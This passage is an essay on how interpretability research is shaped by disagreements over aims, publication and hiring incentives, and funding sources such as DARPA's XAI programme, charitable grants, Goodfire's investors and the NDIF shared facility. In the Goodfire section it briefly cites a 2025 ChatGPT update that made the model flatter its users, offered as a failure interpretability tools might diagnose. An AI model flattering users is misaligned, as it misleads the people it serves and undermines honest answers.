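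Other differences would remain even if everyone wrote more carefully. Gao accepts a better score on a strict test of circuits as progress. The DeepMind team wants to judge ambitious work by its results on tasks, as it would any other approach, and prefers evidence that doesn't rely on interpretability's own concepts. If a new method explained twice as much of a small model but helped with nothing else, Gao would have good reason to count it as progress, but the DeepMind team would still want to see results on a task.

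They also disagree about which models to study. The DeepMind team holds projects on tiny models and on GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because these may have quirks that larger models lack. Gao's plan depends on starting with small models. Experiments could eventually settle this by showing whether the patterns in sparse models also turn up in large ordinary ones. If they do, his team's work will have been a faster way to understand large models. Otherwise, it will mostly have explained a few unusual models.

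This dispute reflects a disagreement about what there is to find. The DeepMind team suspects that networks contain some clear structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, which also matter for performance. It thinks the field's successes have come from the clear part and is content to leave much of the rest unexplained. Full understanding, as Gao uses the term, would have to include the messy part. Gao and colleagues admit that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply, which would limit the promise of ambitious work.

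Bau and the DeepMind team disagree mainly about aims, and no experiment could settle that. Someone who wants to know what thinking is has little reason to care whether they find out before AGI arrives. The team grants that its discussion of North Stars matters less for people with such goals, but would still ask them to test their ideas against something objective.

There is very little data to help decide how many people should do each kind of work. The DeepMind team's advice to the next researcher assumes that most of the field isn't yet pragmatic. This is the team's impression, and it says it can't easily tell how many researchers are attempting full reverse-engineering.

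## What publication and hiring reward

The need for publications and jobs also affects which projects researchers choose, and a common complaint is that careers in machine learning favour quick benchmark gains over slow explanation. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* contains a strong version of this complaint. In this 2019 post, another writer summarised the views of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, and warned that the summary might not match them exactly. According to the post, machine learning researchers get credit for conference papers, which reviewers judge by whether they set a new benchmark record or, more rarely, prove a theorem. Hiring, promotion and tenure depend on those papers.

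This complaint has some merit, but interpretability grew quickly in the years that followed. The evidence better fits a somewhat different complaint, that careers reward work that is quick and looks new, including explanations that nobody has tested thoroughly.

### From a score to a career

Benchmarks begin to create career pressure at peer review, where a reviewer with many papers to judge can compare a new score with the previous best in minutes. Checking a circuit takes much longer because the reviewer has to consider whether a different ablation would have changed the result and whether another circuit would have done as well. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) count it as an advantage that benchmarks reduce complex comparisons to one agreed measure. They add that benchmarks have let machine learning rely less on slower ways of judging progress, such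 as peer review and theory. Research without an agreed measure still depends on these slower methods.

Papers with a clear score are easier to accept. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) reports that some reviewers regard a "state-of-the-art" result, one that beats every earlier system, as a noteworthy or even necessary contribution. It also notes that institutions consider acceptance at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's most prestigious conferences, when they evaluate researchers.

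Hiring committees probably have even less time for each paper. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, quote a scientist who had served on several search committees and couldn't remember "anybody looking at anybody's papers". The committees judged candidates by their number of papers and the prestige of the journals. They also cite figures showing that evolutionary biologists newly hired by the CNRS, the French national research organisation, had an average of 22 publications in 2013, compared with 12.5 in 2005. Machine learning has its own customs, so the numbers don't carry over, but its committees also have to compare candidates whose work they can't read in full.

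Students then copy what succeeded. They learn what a finished project looks like from supervisors and from admired researchers elsewhere. If the supervisors who publish most also train the most students, their habits spread. Koch and Peterson (2024), quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), write that when only record scores earn prestigious publications, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". They partly blame narrow benchmarks for the rapid disappearance of several alternatives to deep learning after about 2014, because deep learning could reliably raise its scores with larger models and more data.

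The two researchers who spent six months on forgotten instructions would be in a weak position at each of these steps. They can explain 40% of an effect, but a reviewer would have no earlier result to compare that with, and a committee would see a gap in their publications.

### How careless methods spread without cheating

Smaldino and McElreath built a simulation to find out whether such pressures could lower the quality of research even if every scientist were honest. It contains 100 labs that test hypotheses and publish the results. Each lab has a level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100, which stands for the care it takes to avoid mistakes. Effort takes time, so a careful lab starts new studies less often. Its chance of starting one in a given time step is

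*h* = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ *e*.

Each lab also has a power, *W*, which is the chance that it gets a positive result when the hypothesis is true. Its false-positive rate, the chance of a positive result when the hypothesis is false, is

*α* = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*) × *e*).

Labs can always publish a positive result on a new hypothesis but never a negative one. One new hypothesis in ten is true.

All labs begin with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.8 / (1 + 0.2 × 75) = 0.05. A study's chance of a positive result is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125. The table applies the same formulas to two less careful labs with the same power.

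| Effort | Studies per step | False-positive rate | Publications per step | Share of publications that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.625 | 0.050 | 0.078 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.267 | 0.256 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.680 | 88% |

The least careful lab publishes almost nine times as often as the most careful one. It even publishes more true findings, 0.08 per step compared with 0.05, because it tests more hypotheses, but a reader can't tell which of its findings are the true ones.

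At the end of each step, the model picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten at random again, and the one with the most credit from its publications founds a new lab, which inherits its parent's methods with occasional small random changes. When Smaldino and McElreath held power fixed and let effort vary, effort fell and false discoveries became common. This happened without any lab cheating or learning that carelessness was rewarded, because careless labs founded more new labs.

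Replication, where one lab repeats another's study, did not stop effort from collapsing in Smaldino and McElreath's model, even under very favourable conditions. A lab could always publish a replication and earned half as much credit for it as for a new result. If another lab failed to replicate its finding, it lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Replications rose from 1% of studies to about 8%, but effort still collapsed. Forcing half of all studies to be replications only slowed the collapse.

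This happens because only the most successful lab in each sample reproduces. In an invented example, a sample contains five careful labs with 40 points each and five careless labs that have each earned 350 points from publications. Four of the careless labs have also lost 400 points each through failed replications, so they rank below all the careful ones. The fifth has avoided that loss by luck. It still has 350 points, so the new lab copies its methods.

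*The natural selection of bad science* also offers some evidence from 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, a study had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect that really existed. Power showed no sign of improving over the period, although critics had been asking for more powerful studies since 1962. This agrees with the model but could have other causes, such as the cost of recruiting more participants.

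*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* notes that numerous publications have based arguments on the model's findings, so its limits matter. The model shows that quality could decline even when researchers are honest, but not that this has happened in any particular field. It also gives little idea of how fast a decline would be. The simulation replaced one lab at each of a million steps, enough to replace all 100 labs about 10,000 times, while modern deep learning has existed for only a few generations of doctoral students. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that committees reward the number of publications. If committees read the papers and could recognise careless ones, low effort would bring less advantage, or none. According to a 2019 follow-up, *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection*, the decline requires only a bottleneck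 in hiring or promotion and an association between getting through it and metrics that people can exploit.

Interpretability could meet these requirements without any benchmarks. Effort here would mean strict testing, for example on several kinds of text or with a harsher ablation. In the BERT study, annotators found patterns even for most random directions, so a researcher who stopped at such a lenient method would nearly always have a finding to report. Something similar happened on a small scale when the researcher replicating OpenAI's work on sparse models chose zero ablation, with no intent to mislead. It gave smaller, better-looking circuits that were perhaps less faithful.

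### What influential papers value

Birhane and colleagues read the 100 most-cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They went through each abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every quality presented as desirable. Performance was the most common, appearing in 96% of the papers. Generalisation appeared in 89%, quantitative evidence in 85% and novelty in 77%. Generalisation usually meant good performance on several datasets or tasks, and many papers used words such as "progress" and "improvement" as synonyms for higher accuracy.

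This supports the claim that the field prizes performance, but it doesn't show that performance made these papers successful. Birhane and colleagues chose influential papers and had no comparison group. Papers that nobody cites may praise performance just as often. A paper counted if it presented performance as desirable anywhere in the sections the annotators read, so a mainly explanatory paper could be among the 96%. The annotators agreed only moderately about which values a given paper contained, though they agreed well about which were most common overall.

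The same study found that papers usually cited other researchers' needs as their justification, including the need to understand things such as how pre-training affects a model's robustness. Only 4% rigorously explained how the work would meet a need in society. Appealing to researchers' curiosity was quite normal, at least in these papers, which is some evidence against the idea that machine learning has no room for explanation.

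A better test would be whether papers that emphasize performance do better than otherwise similar papers that emphasize understanding. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) tracks research values across far more of computer science, but leaves to future work whether those values correlate with citations, funding or author seniority.

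Koch and colleagues looked at behaviour instead of wording. They analysed 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition, using Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers and their datasets. For each task, they calculated how unevenly researchers used the available datasets, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. For example, if a task has four datasets, and researchers have used one of them seven times and the others once each, the coefficient is 0.60 in the version Koch and colleagues used.

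That was the median coefficient for all tasks in 2020. Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, after allowing for the size and age of the tasks. Datasets from only twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses across the whole catalogue. Researchers were creating new datasets, but other researchers used them less.

A career incentive would produce this pattern. A good score on a famous dataset shows that a researcher can compete, even if a less famous dataset would suit the problem better. But Koch and colleagues also give benign reasons for concentration. A benchmark becomes informative only when many people use it, and some data, such as medical records, are available to few institutions. The trend was also weaker in NLP, where much of the work on interpreting language models takes place.

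Building datasets has been in a similar position to explaining models. It is slow work, and Koch and colleagues report that the field undervalues it compared with new algorithms. NeurIPS responded by creating a separate track for datasets and benchmarks. Koch and colleagues welcome the track as a way to reward this work, but they doubt it will be enough, since building a large dataset takes money that most institutions don't have.

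### Growth, novelty and rigour

According to Mosbach and colleagues, the NLP conferences ACL and EMNLP published 90 papers on interpretability and analysis in 2020, the first year of their interpretability track, and 160 in 2023. The track grew by 78%, faster than any other that had existed since 2020.

Explanatory work outgrew rivals with well-established scores, which is evidence that the demand for benchmark gains did not shut it out. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* had already suggested three reasons researchers might take up interpretability. Few laboratories can train the largest models, so people without much computing power need other ways to stay relevant. Interpretability also offered plenty of easy discoveries at the time, and its methods resemble traditional science, which some people find motivating. The first two reasons are career incentives that favour explanatory work.

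These figures count published papers, not the share of submissions that reviewers accepted. If submissions grew even faster, getting an interpretability paper accepted became harder. The track also covers much more than reverse-engineering. A student can train a few probes in time for every deadline, but someone trying to work out a circuit may need to skip several. The growth is therefore strong evidence that people can publish interpretability research, but little evidence about whether they can publish work that takes as long as reverse-engineering.

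Orgad and colleagues, who work in the field, argue that a new interpretability method can get into a conference on novelty alone, without anyone showing that it is useful. Reviewers may dismiss a practical application as "merely engineering", so researchers gain little from the extra work of showing that their method helps anyone. Orgad and colleagues say that interpretability lacks the "forcing function" that benchmarks provide elsewhere in machine learning.

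They support this with the workshop where, for 21.8% of submissions, at least one reviewer found the work insufficiently actionable. The figure is hard to interpret. The workshop was about actionable interpretability, so people submitting to it had presumably tried harder than most to be useful, and work submitted elsewhere might do worse. But its reviewers also had more reason than usual to look for this fault, and one objection was enough for a paper to be counted. If each paper had three reviewers who judged independently, a typical reviewer would need to raise the objection for only about 8% of papers to produce the same total. The workshop shows that some papers fall short of the standard, but it can't show that other venues fail to reward those that meet it.

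Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has the impression that researchers already do too much curiosity-led work because they enjoy it. That would be surprising if doing open-ended explanation strongly hurt researchers' careers.

Leo Gao complains that when researchers put a circuit through a stricter test, the result usually looks no more impressive than an older circuit that passed an easier one, and few people want to write that paper. For example, the invented circuit scored 0.86 with a mild ablation and 0.33 with a harsh one. A researcher who reports 0.33 has learned more about how much the circuit depends on the rest of the model, but reviewers who compare only the scores will prefer a rival's 0.86. Gao thinks the remedy is social, and that the field should learn to value rigour much more.

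Gao's observation is the closest of these to the selection model. Stricter testing takes more effort and makes a result look worse, so researchers who avoid it can publish more. The observation by Orgad and colleagues fits the model's other main assumption, that new positive results earn the most credit. Both observations concern competition among interpretability researchers, and neither requires anyone to chase benchmark scores. Nanda's team mostly describes researchers' tastes, though lenient reviewers would make those tastes easier to follow.

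Interpretability researchers also face pressure to do well on benchmarks. The trade-off curve for sparse autoencoders gave them a quick signal like those available in the rest of machine learning, and they competed on it. Shared tests such as MIB are better designed, but they too will reward people for raising a number. *Position* points out that machine learning also overvalues formal guarantees proved for idealised settings, so rewarding theorems instead of scores isn't a safe alternative.

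Orgad and colleagues want more practical work and say the field doesn't reward it. Gao says the same of rigour, and Olah said it of explanation. They may all be right, since a system that counts new papers would neglect all three. But people readily notice when others undervalue the work they care about, and none of these researchers has measured the effect. Measuring it would require comparing acceptance rates for strict and lenient interpretability papers, or following doctoral students in interpretability and in benchmark-driven fields to see who gets the jobs.

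### Places to publish explanations and failures

Olah responded to the incentives he described by helping to found *Distill*, a journal that launched in 2017 and published online articles that explained or visualized machine learning. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* compares the journal to an adapter between the new style of research and the old way of judging it. *Distill* looked enough like an ordinary academic journal that other researchers took its articles seriously and cited them, so authors could use them to build a career. It also accepted work that a conference might have turned away, including articles that only explained an existing idea more clearly. Its format allowed interactive diagrams, which help readers explore hundreds of neurons.

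The journal *Distill*, which paused publication in 2021, succeeded as a place for explanatory work. Much of mechanistic interpretability builds on its "Circuits" series, and its expository articles became standard references. Its effect on hiring is less clear, because that depended on committees giving a *Distill* article the same weight as a conference paper.

Some interpretability teams now publish on websites they run themselves. The best known is the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes long illustrated papers and short updates on work in progress. A team with its own site doesn't have to persuade a reviewer that a result is novel or cut a long explanation to fit a page limit. But it also loses the check that a sceptical reviewer provides, so readers have to judge for themselves how far to trust the result. This probably suits company researchers,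 whose employers can judge their work directly, better than it suits students who will need to impress a committee that doesn't know them.

The short updates inspired others, including one that the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind published while sparse autoencoders were still its main interest. It collected work that didn't yet meet the team's standard for a paper, including replications and negative results. The team expected to be wrong about some of it and asked readers to treat it like ideas a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

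One of these pieces was about dead features, dictionary entries in a sparse autoencoder that never activate. To reduce the number of dead features, Anthropic's team had proposed "ghost grads", an extra term in the training objective, in a January update. DeepMind's researchers tried it and found it did worse than an existing method, resampling. They then scaled the extra term by the proportion of features that were dead, which made it competitive, but they saw no compelling reason to switch. They also tried several suggestions from Anthropic's February update and adopted only one, a training algorithm setting that sometimes helped and otherwise made no difference.

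Another piece reported a failure. The researchers wanted to test sparse autoencoders on small models with a known mechanism, and tried using models that a tool called Tracr had compiled from readable programs. They first had to compress these models to produce superposition, but ran into a range of difficulties and came to suspect that compression might be very hard without changing the algorithm they were trying to preserve. They also tried a well-known toy model of superposition, but found it too simple to be very informative about language models.

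In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, other labs never hear about a failed attempt at something new, so they may repeat it. Informal updates let researchers share such failures, as well as replications, quickly. Anyone planning to use ghost grads or compressed Tracr models could learn from DeepMind's attempts before spending weeks on their own. The same DeepMind team later announced its doubts about sparse autoencoders in a similar post.

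Informal updates do less to change what researchers get credit for. DeepMind's team presented its failures as work that fell short of a paper, and in the same post it announced a forthcoming paper on an improved autoencoder. A doctoral student who published only the failures would have helped the same readers but received no credit from a committee that counts papers.

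## Who pays for the research and for how long

Slow research also needs someone to pay for it until it produces results. AI companies, charitable funders, governments and investors all pay for interpretability research, but they want different things from it and are willing to wait different lengths of time.

### How many people there are to pay

In the 2025 essay *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, guessed that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. Ho was arguing for much more investment in the field, so he had some reason to stress how small it was. He presumably also defined the field more narrowly than Mosbach and colleagues, who counted 160 papers on interpretability and analysis at just two conferences in 2023.

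Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents work on the pragmatic approach. The number of people could be well above 60, because two people who each spend half their time on it count as one full-time equivalent.

But the two estimates probably don't cover the same people. The review's list of names for this approach includes Dario Amodei, who runs a company, and the philosopher David Chalmers. Many researchers also don't fit into one approach, since they may train a probe one month and trace a circuit the next. These figures are compatible with the Google DeepMind team's impression that most of the field isn't pragmatic, but they are too rough to confirm it.

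### Company salaries and release dates

AI companies don't usually say how much they spend on interpretability. Their researchers are salaried, so they don't have to apply for grants, and they can study models whose internals outsiders can't examine. This can give them time to explore. For example, the group that looked for a chat model's "assistant" character could spend a month or two without a clear goal.

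A company can change its priorities faster than most funders. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Interpretability was part of the plan, and OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that the team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety.

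Leike's account is direct testimony that product priorities affected safety researchers, though it comes from someone who left over a disagreement. It doesn't show that OpenAI lost interest in interpretability. The company published its sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 a month later, and in 2025 it was still paying for Leo Gao's research on sparse models, work that has no obvious use in a product.

Release dates may also put pressure on researchers. Anthropic published its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 together with the model, so the researchers had to finish in time for the launch. Deadlines like this favour tools that already work over tools that need another year. Presumably they also draw people away from slower projects, but the audit is no evidence that this happened.

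DeepMind's team attributed its change of strategy to disappointing results and its belief that AGI might arrive soon. A researcher with guaranteed funding for life could have made the same decision for the same reasons, so the change does not show that the employer was impatient.

### DARPA's four-year programme

Governments tend to publish what they want from the research they fund, and DARPA's explainable AI programme, XAI, is unusually well documented. The call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asked for four years of work starting in May 2017. It offered contracts and other agreements, but no grants. The research was meant for people who depend on an AI system's decisions, such as an intelligence analyst who needs to know why a program recommended investigating something. DARPA ruled out work that would mainly produce gradual improvements. It also refused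 to fund neighbouring subjects, such as how to model a program's user, "for the sake of that research alone".

David Gunning, who managed DARPA's programme until 2019, told prospective bidders in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) that the agency expected to fund 8 to 12 development teams at $800,000 to $2 million a year each. DARPA chose eleven teams, which at the planned rates would have cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years. Charles River Analytics, which led a team that included Brown University and the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million, near the top of the planned range for a single team.

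The programme needed results, so DARPA set deadlines for the researchers. For the first 18 months, the teams were to demonstrate their systems on problems they chose. For the remaining 30, they were to compete on common problems set by a government evaluator, and at the end they were to hand over working software. A twelfth team, which studied the psychology of explanation, had to give DARPA a first report after six months, a final report after 12, and a computational model of explanation after 24.

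DARPA also set out how it would judge an explanation. Gunning's criteria were whether users found it clear and useful, whether it helped them predict what the system would do, whether they performed their task better, and whether they trusted the system to the right degree. Letting users correct the system's errors earned extra credit. None of these criteria directly tests faithfulness, though they suit a tool for analysts.

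Parts of the plan changed as the research went on. The psychologists couldn't produce their computational model, though their descriptive models helped other teams design user studies. DARPA also dropped the common test problems, because the managers decided that they would learn more from a variety of problems. For the last year, the evaluator developed a system for scoring the user studies on such things as the choice of task and participants, the hypothesis and the analysis. The teams were therefore judged partly on how carefully they had tested their explanations, regardless of the results. This made it harder to tell which team's method was best.

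By 2021, about 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's user studies. Turek, Gunning's successor, reported in the slides *Explainable AI (XAI)* that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make them do worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. In one study, radiologists who saw examples chosen to explain a program's diagnoses of collapsed lungs were better at predicting what the program would diagnose than whether a lung had collapsed.

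Some teams also reported the kind of gains that machine learning researchers usually reward. A method called Guided Zoom checks whether an image classifier bases its decision on the same kind of evidence as it did in training. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. But one group compared four combinations of saliency maps and explanations based on expected reward, and found that none was clearly best.

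The people who ran XAI concluded that it had made a significant contribution and had stimulated research outside the programme. But they were judging their own work, and nobody knows what the same researchers would have done with the same money and no milestones. The programme shows that milestones don't exclude basic research, since some of its money went to network dissection, a method that matches individual units in an image model with the visual concepts they respond to. David Bau, who later wrote the defence of curiosity, had helped to invent the method.

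### Smaller grants and their renewals

Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) is one of the largest charitable funders of AI safety research. In 2021 it invited proposals on interpretability and three other subjects, offering up to $1 million for up to two years, and said that people who did outstanding work might be invited to apply for larger and longer grants. In early 2025 it announced another call for proposals, worth roughly $40 million across 21 research areas. Only some of those areas dealt with the internal workings of models, so the total is a poor guide to how much interpretability received.

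The terms of the 2021 call show how a funder's need for results can put pressure on a researcher even without milestones. Someone with a ten-year question had two years to look outstanding. This created an incentive to choose quicker questions, but it is only an assumption that researchers did so.

The British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. It started with £15 million and offered £50,000 to £1 million per project for research on subjects including interpretability. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) made its clearest commitment to interpretability in 2024, when it awarded $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared computing facility.

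Orgad and colleagues complain that the field doesn't reward usefulness, which suggests that this funding doesn't come with strong pressure for practical results. Researchers may still feel pressure to work quickly if funders judge them mostly by publications, because a renewal review would then hurry them towards the next paper while leaving them free to ignore practical uses.

### Investors and customers

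Goodfire raised $50 million from investors in April 2025 and another $150 million in February 2026. This is more than twice the upper estimate for DARPA's eleven teams, though the comparison is loose because a company also has to pay for products and sales. Investors expect the company to become much more valuable, but they don't set research milestones as DARPA did. Goodfire will need revenue or further investment before the money runs out.

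Goodfire wants to sell, in effect, the ability to debug a neural network. Its essay describes tools that would trace bad behaviour to parts of a model or to its training data, and then make precise repairs. Ho gives the example of the 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Expert testers felt that something was off before the release but had no way to diagnose the problem, so a company that could supply a diagnosis would have customers.

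Goodfire also studies scientific models, such as Evo 2, the Arc Institute's model of DNA sequences. Its researchers found that they could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the model's activations. Commercial pressure may be good for research here, because biologists can check the finding against independent evidence of how species are related. Researchers can rarely do this for a finding about how a language model represents refusal.

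The risk is that paying customers will draw researchers towards whatever sells this year. There is little public evidence so far on whether this happens. In November 2025 Goodfire published work on how models memorise data and on the assumptions built into interpretability methods for language, neither of which looks like a response to a customer. A young company with plenty of money can afford such work, so this doesn't show what would happen if revenue fell short. Ho writes that success isn't guaranteed and that the most important science is done where it may fail.

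### Surviving three renewals

A simple calculation shows how much the length of a grant can matter. Imagine a research programme that pays off only after eight years and lives on two-year grants. It has to be renewed three times. If each renewal has an independent 60% chance, the programme reaches the end with a probability of

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22.

A programme with a 90% chance of passing each renewal review has a 73% chance of passing three. If the chance at each review is 60%, the chance of passing all three is 22%, so a review that seems only moderately strict can end most programmes when it is repeated. With four-year grants, a programme faces only one renewal, so its chance stays at 60%.

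This alone doesn't prove that longer grants are better, because a funder also wants to stop paying for bad programmes. Suppose a funder starts 100 programmes, of which 20 would produce useful results if they lasted eight years and 80 never would. The 20 have no useful results before then, so a review of results can't distinguish them from the other 80, and every programme has a 60% chance of passing each review.

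The funder could instead review the quality of the researchers' methods. It would ask whether they made predictions that could have failed, compared their explanations with simple alternatives, and reported what went wrong. Suppose that good programmes pass this review 90% of the time and other programmes pass it 50% of the time. The table shows the average outcome under each arrangement. A programme-year is one year of funding for one programme.

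| Arrangement | Programmes that pay off | Programme-years funded | Programme-years per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year grants, review of results | 4.3 | 435 | 101 |
| Four-year grants, review of results | 12.0 | 640 | 53 |
| One eight-year grant, no review | 20.0 | 800 | 40 |
| Two-year grants, review of method | 14.6 | 438 | 30 |

Two-year grants cost the most per success despite looking cheap, because most of the money goes to programmes that the funder later abandons. A single long grant costs much less per success, even though it pays for all 80 failures. Reviewing the method lowers the cost per success further, for almost the same total cost as the two-year grants.

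That last result assumes that good programmes have better methods. If the other 80 also passed 90% of the time, the programme-years needed per success would rise to 47, and the funder would do better to give eight-year grants and skip the reviews. Careful people can work on hopeless questions, but a reviewer can examine the quality of a test in the second year, when it may be too early to judge the value of the answer.

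The example also understates the case for reviewing results. Real programmes usually give some early signs of progress, such as the correct prediction about forgotten instructions in month seven of the invented project described earlier. If such signs are reliable, stopping a programme that lacks them frees money for something better. Renewals also aren't independent, since a reviewer who liked a programme once will probably like it again. If the same programmes passed every time, 60% of all programmes would survive all three reviews instead of 22%.

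### What studies of science funding found

The best-known evidence on funding research patiently comes from American biomedicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of paying for research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds individual scientists for five years at a time. Its first review is lenient, and scientists who fail a review get further support for a period while they find other money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds specific projects for about three to five years, and the money ends if the grant isn't renewed.

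The three economists followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. The economists compared them with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but worked mainly with NIH money, because the HHMI scientists were already exceptional and a comparison with ordinary NIH grantees would have been misleading. They then weighted the groups so that their records before the appointments were similar, including how fast their output had been growing.

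After their appointments, the HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than this comparison suggested they would have otherwise. The number of their papers in the most-cited 1% rose by 96%. They also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier paper, after allowing for the papers' age. One would expect this if the scientists had started taking bigger risks, and it is harder to explain if HHMI had merely picked people who were about to succeed anyway. The subjects of their papers also changed in ways that suggested they were exploring new questions.

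The study can't show that the length of the grants was responsible, because HHMI also offers generous sums, prestige, freedom to change subject and a gentle first review. Nobody assigned the scientists at random, so HHMI's committees may have seen promise in them that didn't show in their publication records.

The result may not carry over to interpretability. Biologists may wait months for an experiment with animals, while someone studying a small language model can run dozens of experiments in a day. Five years is also a long time in a field where the models under study go out of date, and if AGI arrived in that time, the patience might be wasted. But the study's main idea, that people take more risks when an early failure doesn't end their funding, isn't specific to biology. HHMI chose researchers with strong records, so the study supports giving similar researchers five years without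 a review much more strongly than it supports doing the same for a new doctoral student.

A funder that does hold reviews has to decide what to look at, and citations are the easiest thing to count. In *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016 working paper; journal version 2017), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan examined whether early citations are a fair measure of unusual research. They treated a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, and as more novel if those journals came from distant areas. For example, the first paper to cite a neuroscience journal alongside one on compilers would score higher than the first to combine journals from two neighbouring branches of statistics.

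Wang, Veugelers and Stephan applied this measure to 1,056,936 research articles from 2001, in all disciplines, and tracked their citations. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited in the long run, but less likely in the short run. They also tended to appear in journals with a lower impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's recent articles are cited. A committee that judged papers by their journals, or by their citations after two or three years, would therefore tend to underrate the ones that later mattered most. NBER's *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016), a summary of the work, adds that expert reviewers are often too cautious about unusual research.

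In the invented example, novelty may lower the programme's chance at each renewal even when the programme is good. But the study covers papers, not grants, so it doesn't show that longer funding would produce more novel papers. Its measure of novelty would miss a new idea in a paper with ordinary references. It also treats citations as the final measure of a paper's worth.

The study covers every discipline, so it is less tied to the life sciences than the comparison of HHMI and NIH. Its numbers still don't apply directly to machine learning, where work circulates quickly, often through preprints and websites that a journal database leaves out. Recognition might come in months instead of years, or it might take just as long because people need that time to find a use for the idea. The fact-editing methods that grew out of the 2021 work on keys and values appeared only a year later, but that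 is one case, and people remember it because it succeeded.

### Sharing the largest models

Funders can also support slow research by making it cheaper. A model with 405 billion parameters, such as the largest version of Llama 3.1, takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Holding it requires at least eleven graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A university group that wants to study such a model has to pay for all of them, even while they sit idle, so it gets less for its money the longer the researchers spend thinking about their results.

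The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Bau leads from Northeastern University, avoids this by letting many groups use the same copy of a model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system works. A researcher writes an experiment in NNsight, an extension of PyTorch, the software most people in the field already use. The experiment might read the activations at one layer, replace those of a single attention head, and record how the output changes. NNsight first collects these steps into an "intervention graph", a description of what to read and what to change, and then sends it to NDIF's computers, where the model is already loaded. Those computers run the experiment and return the results.

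Ordinary commercial access to a model isn't enough for this kind of work because users can only send and receive text and can't see the activations. Before NDIF, a group that needed them usually had to run the model itself or choose a smaller one. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed the machine learning literature and found a growing gap in size between the leading models and those whose internals researchers study. Critics often complain that interpretability results come from tiny models, which researchers use at least partly because of cost.

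A shared system such as NDIF makes the end of a grant somewhat less damaging. The group loses salaries but still has access to large models, so a student or a professor with a few spare hours a week can keep a project going until the next application. Sharing also makes it easier to repeat someone else's experiment, since everyone can run it on the same model. These benefits seem likely but would be hard to measure, because nobody can observe which projects would have ended without NDIF.

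NDIF can only host open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods share this limit, even though the research is often motivated by concern about the most powerful models, which companies usually keep closed. They add that people outside the field rarely have the knowledge of model internals and specialised software that the methods require. NDIF removes the cost of the hardware but solves neither problem. Projects that rely on it will also need someone to keep paying its running costs after the NSF's $9 million is spent.
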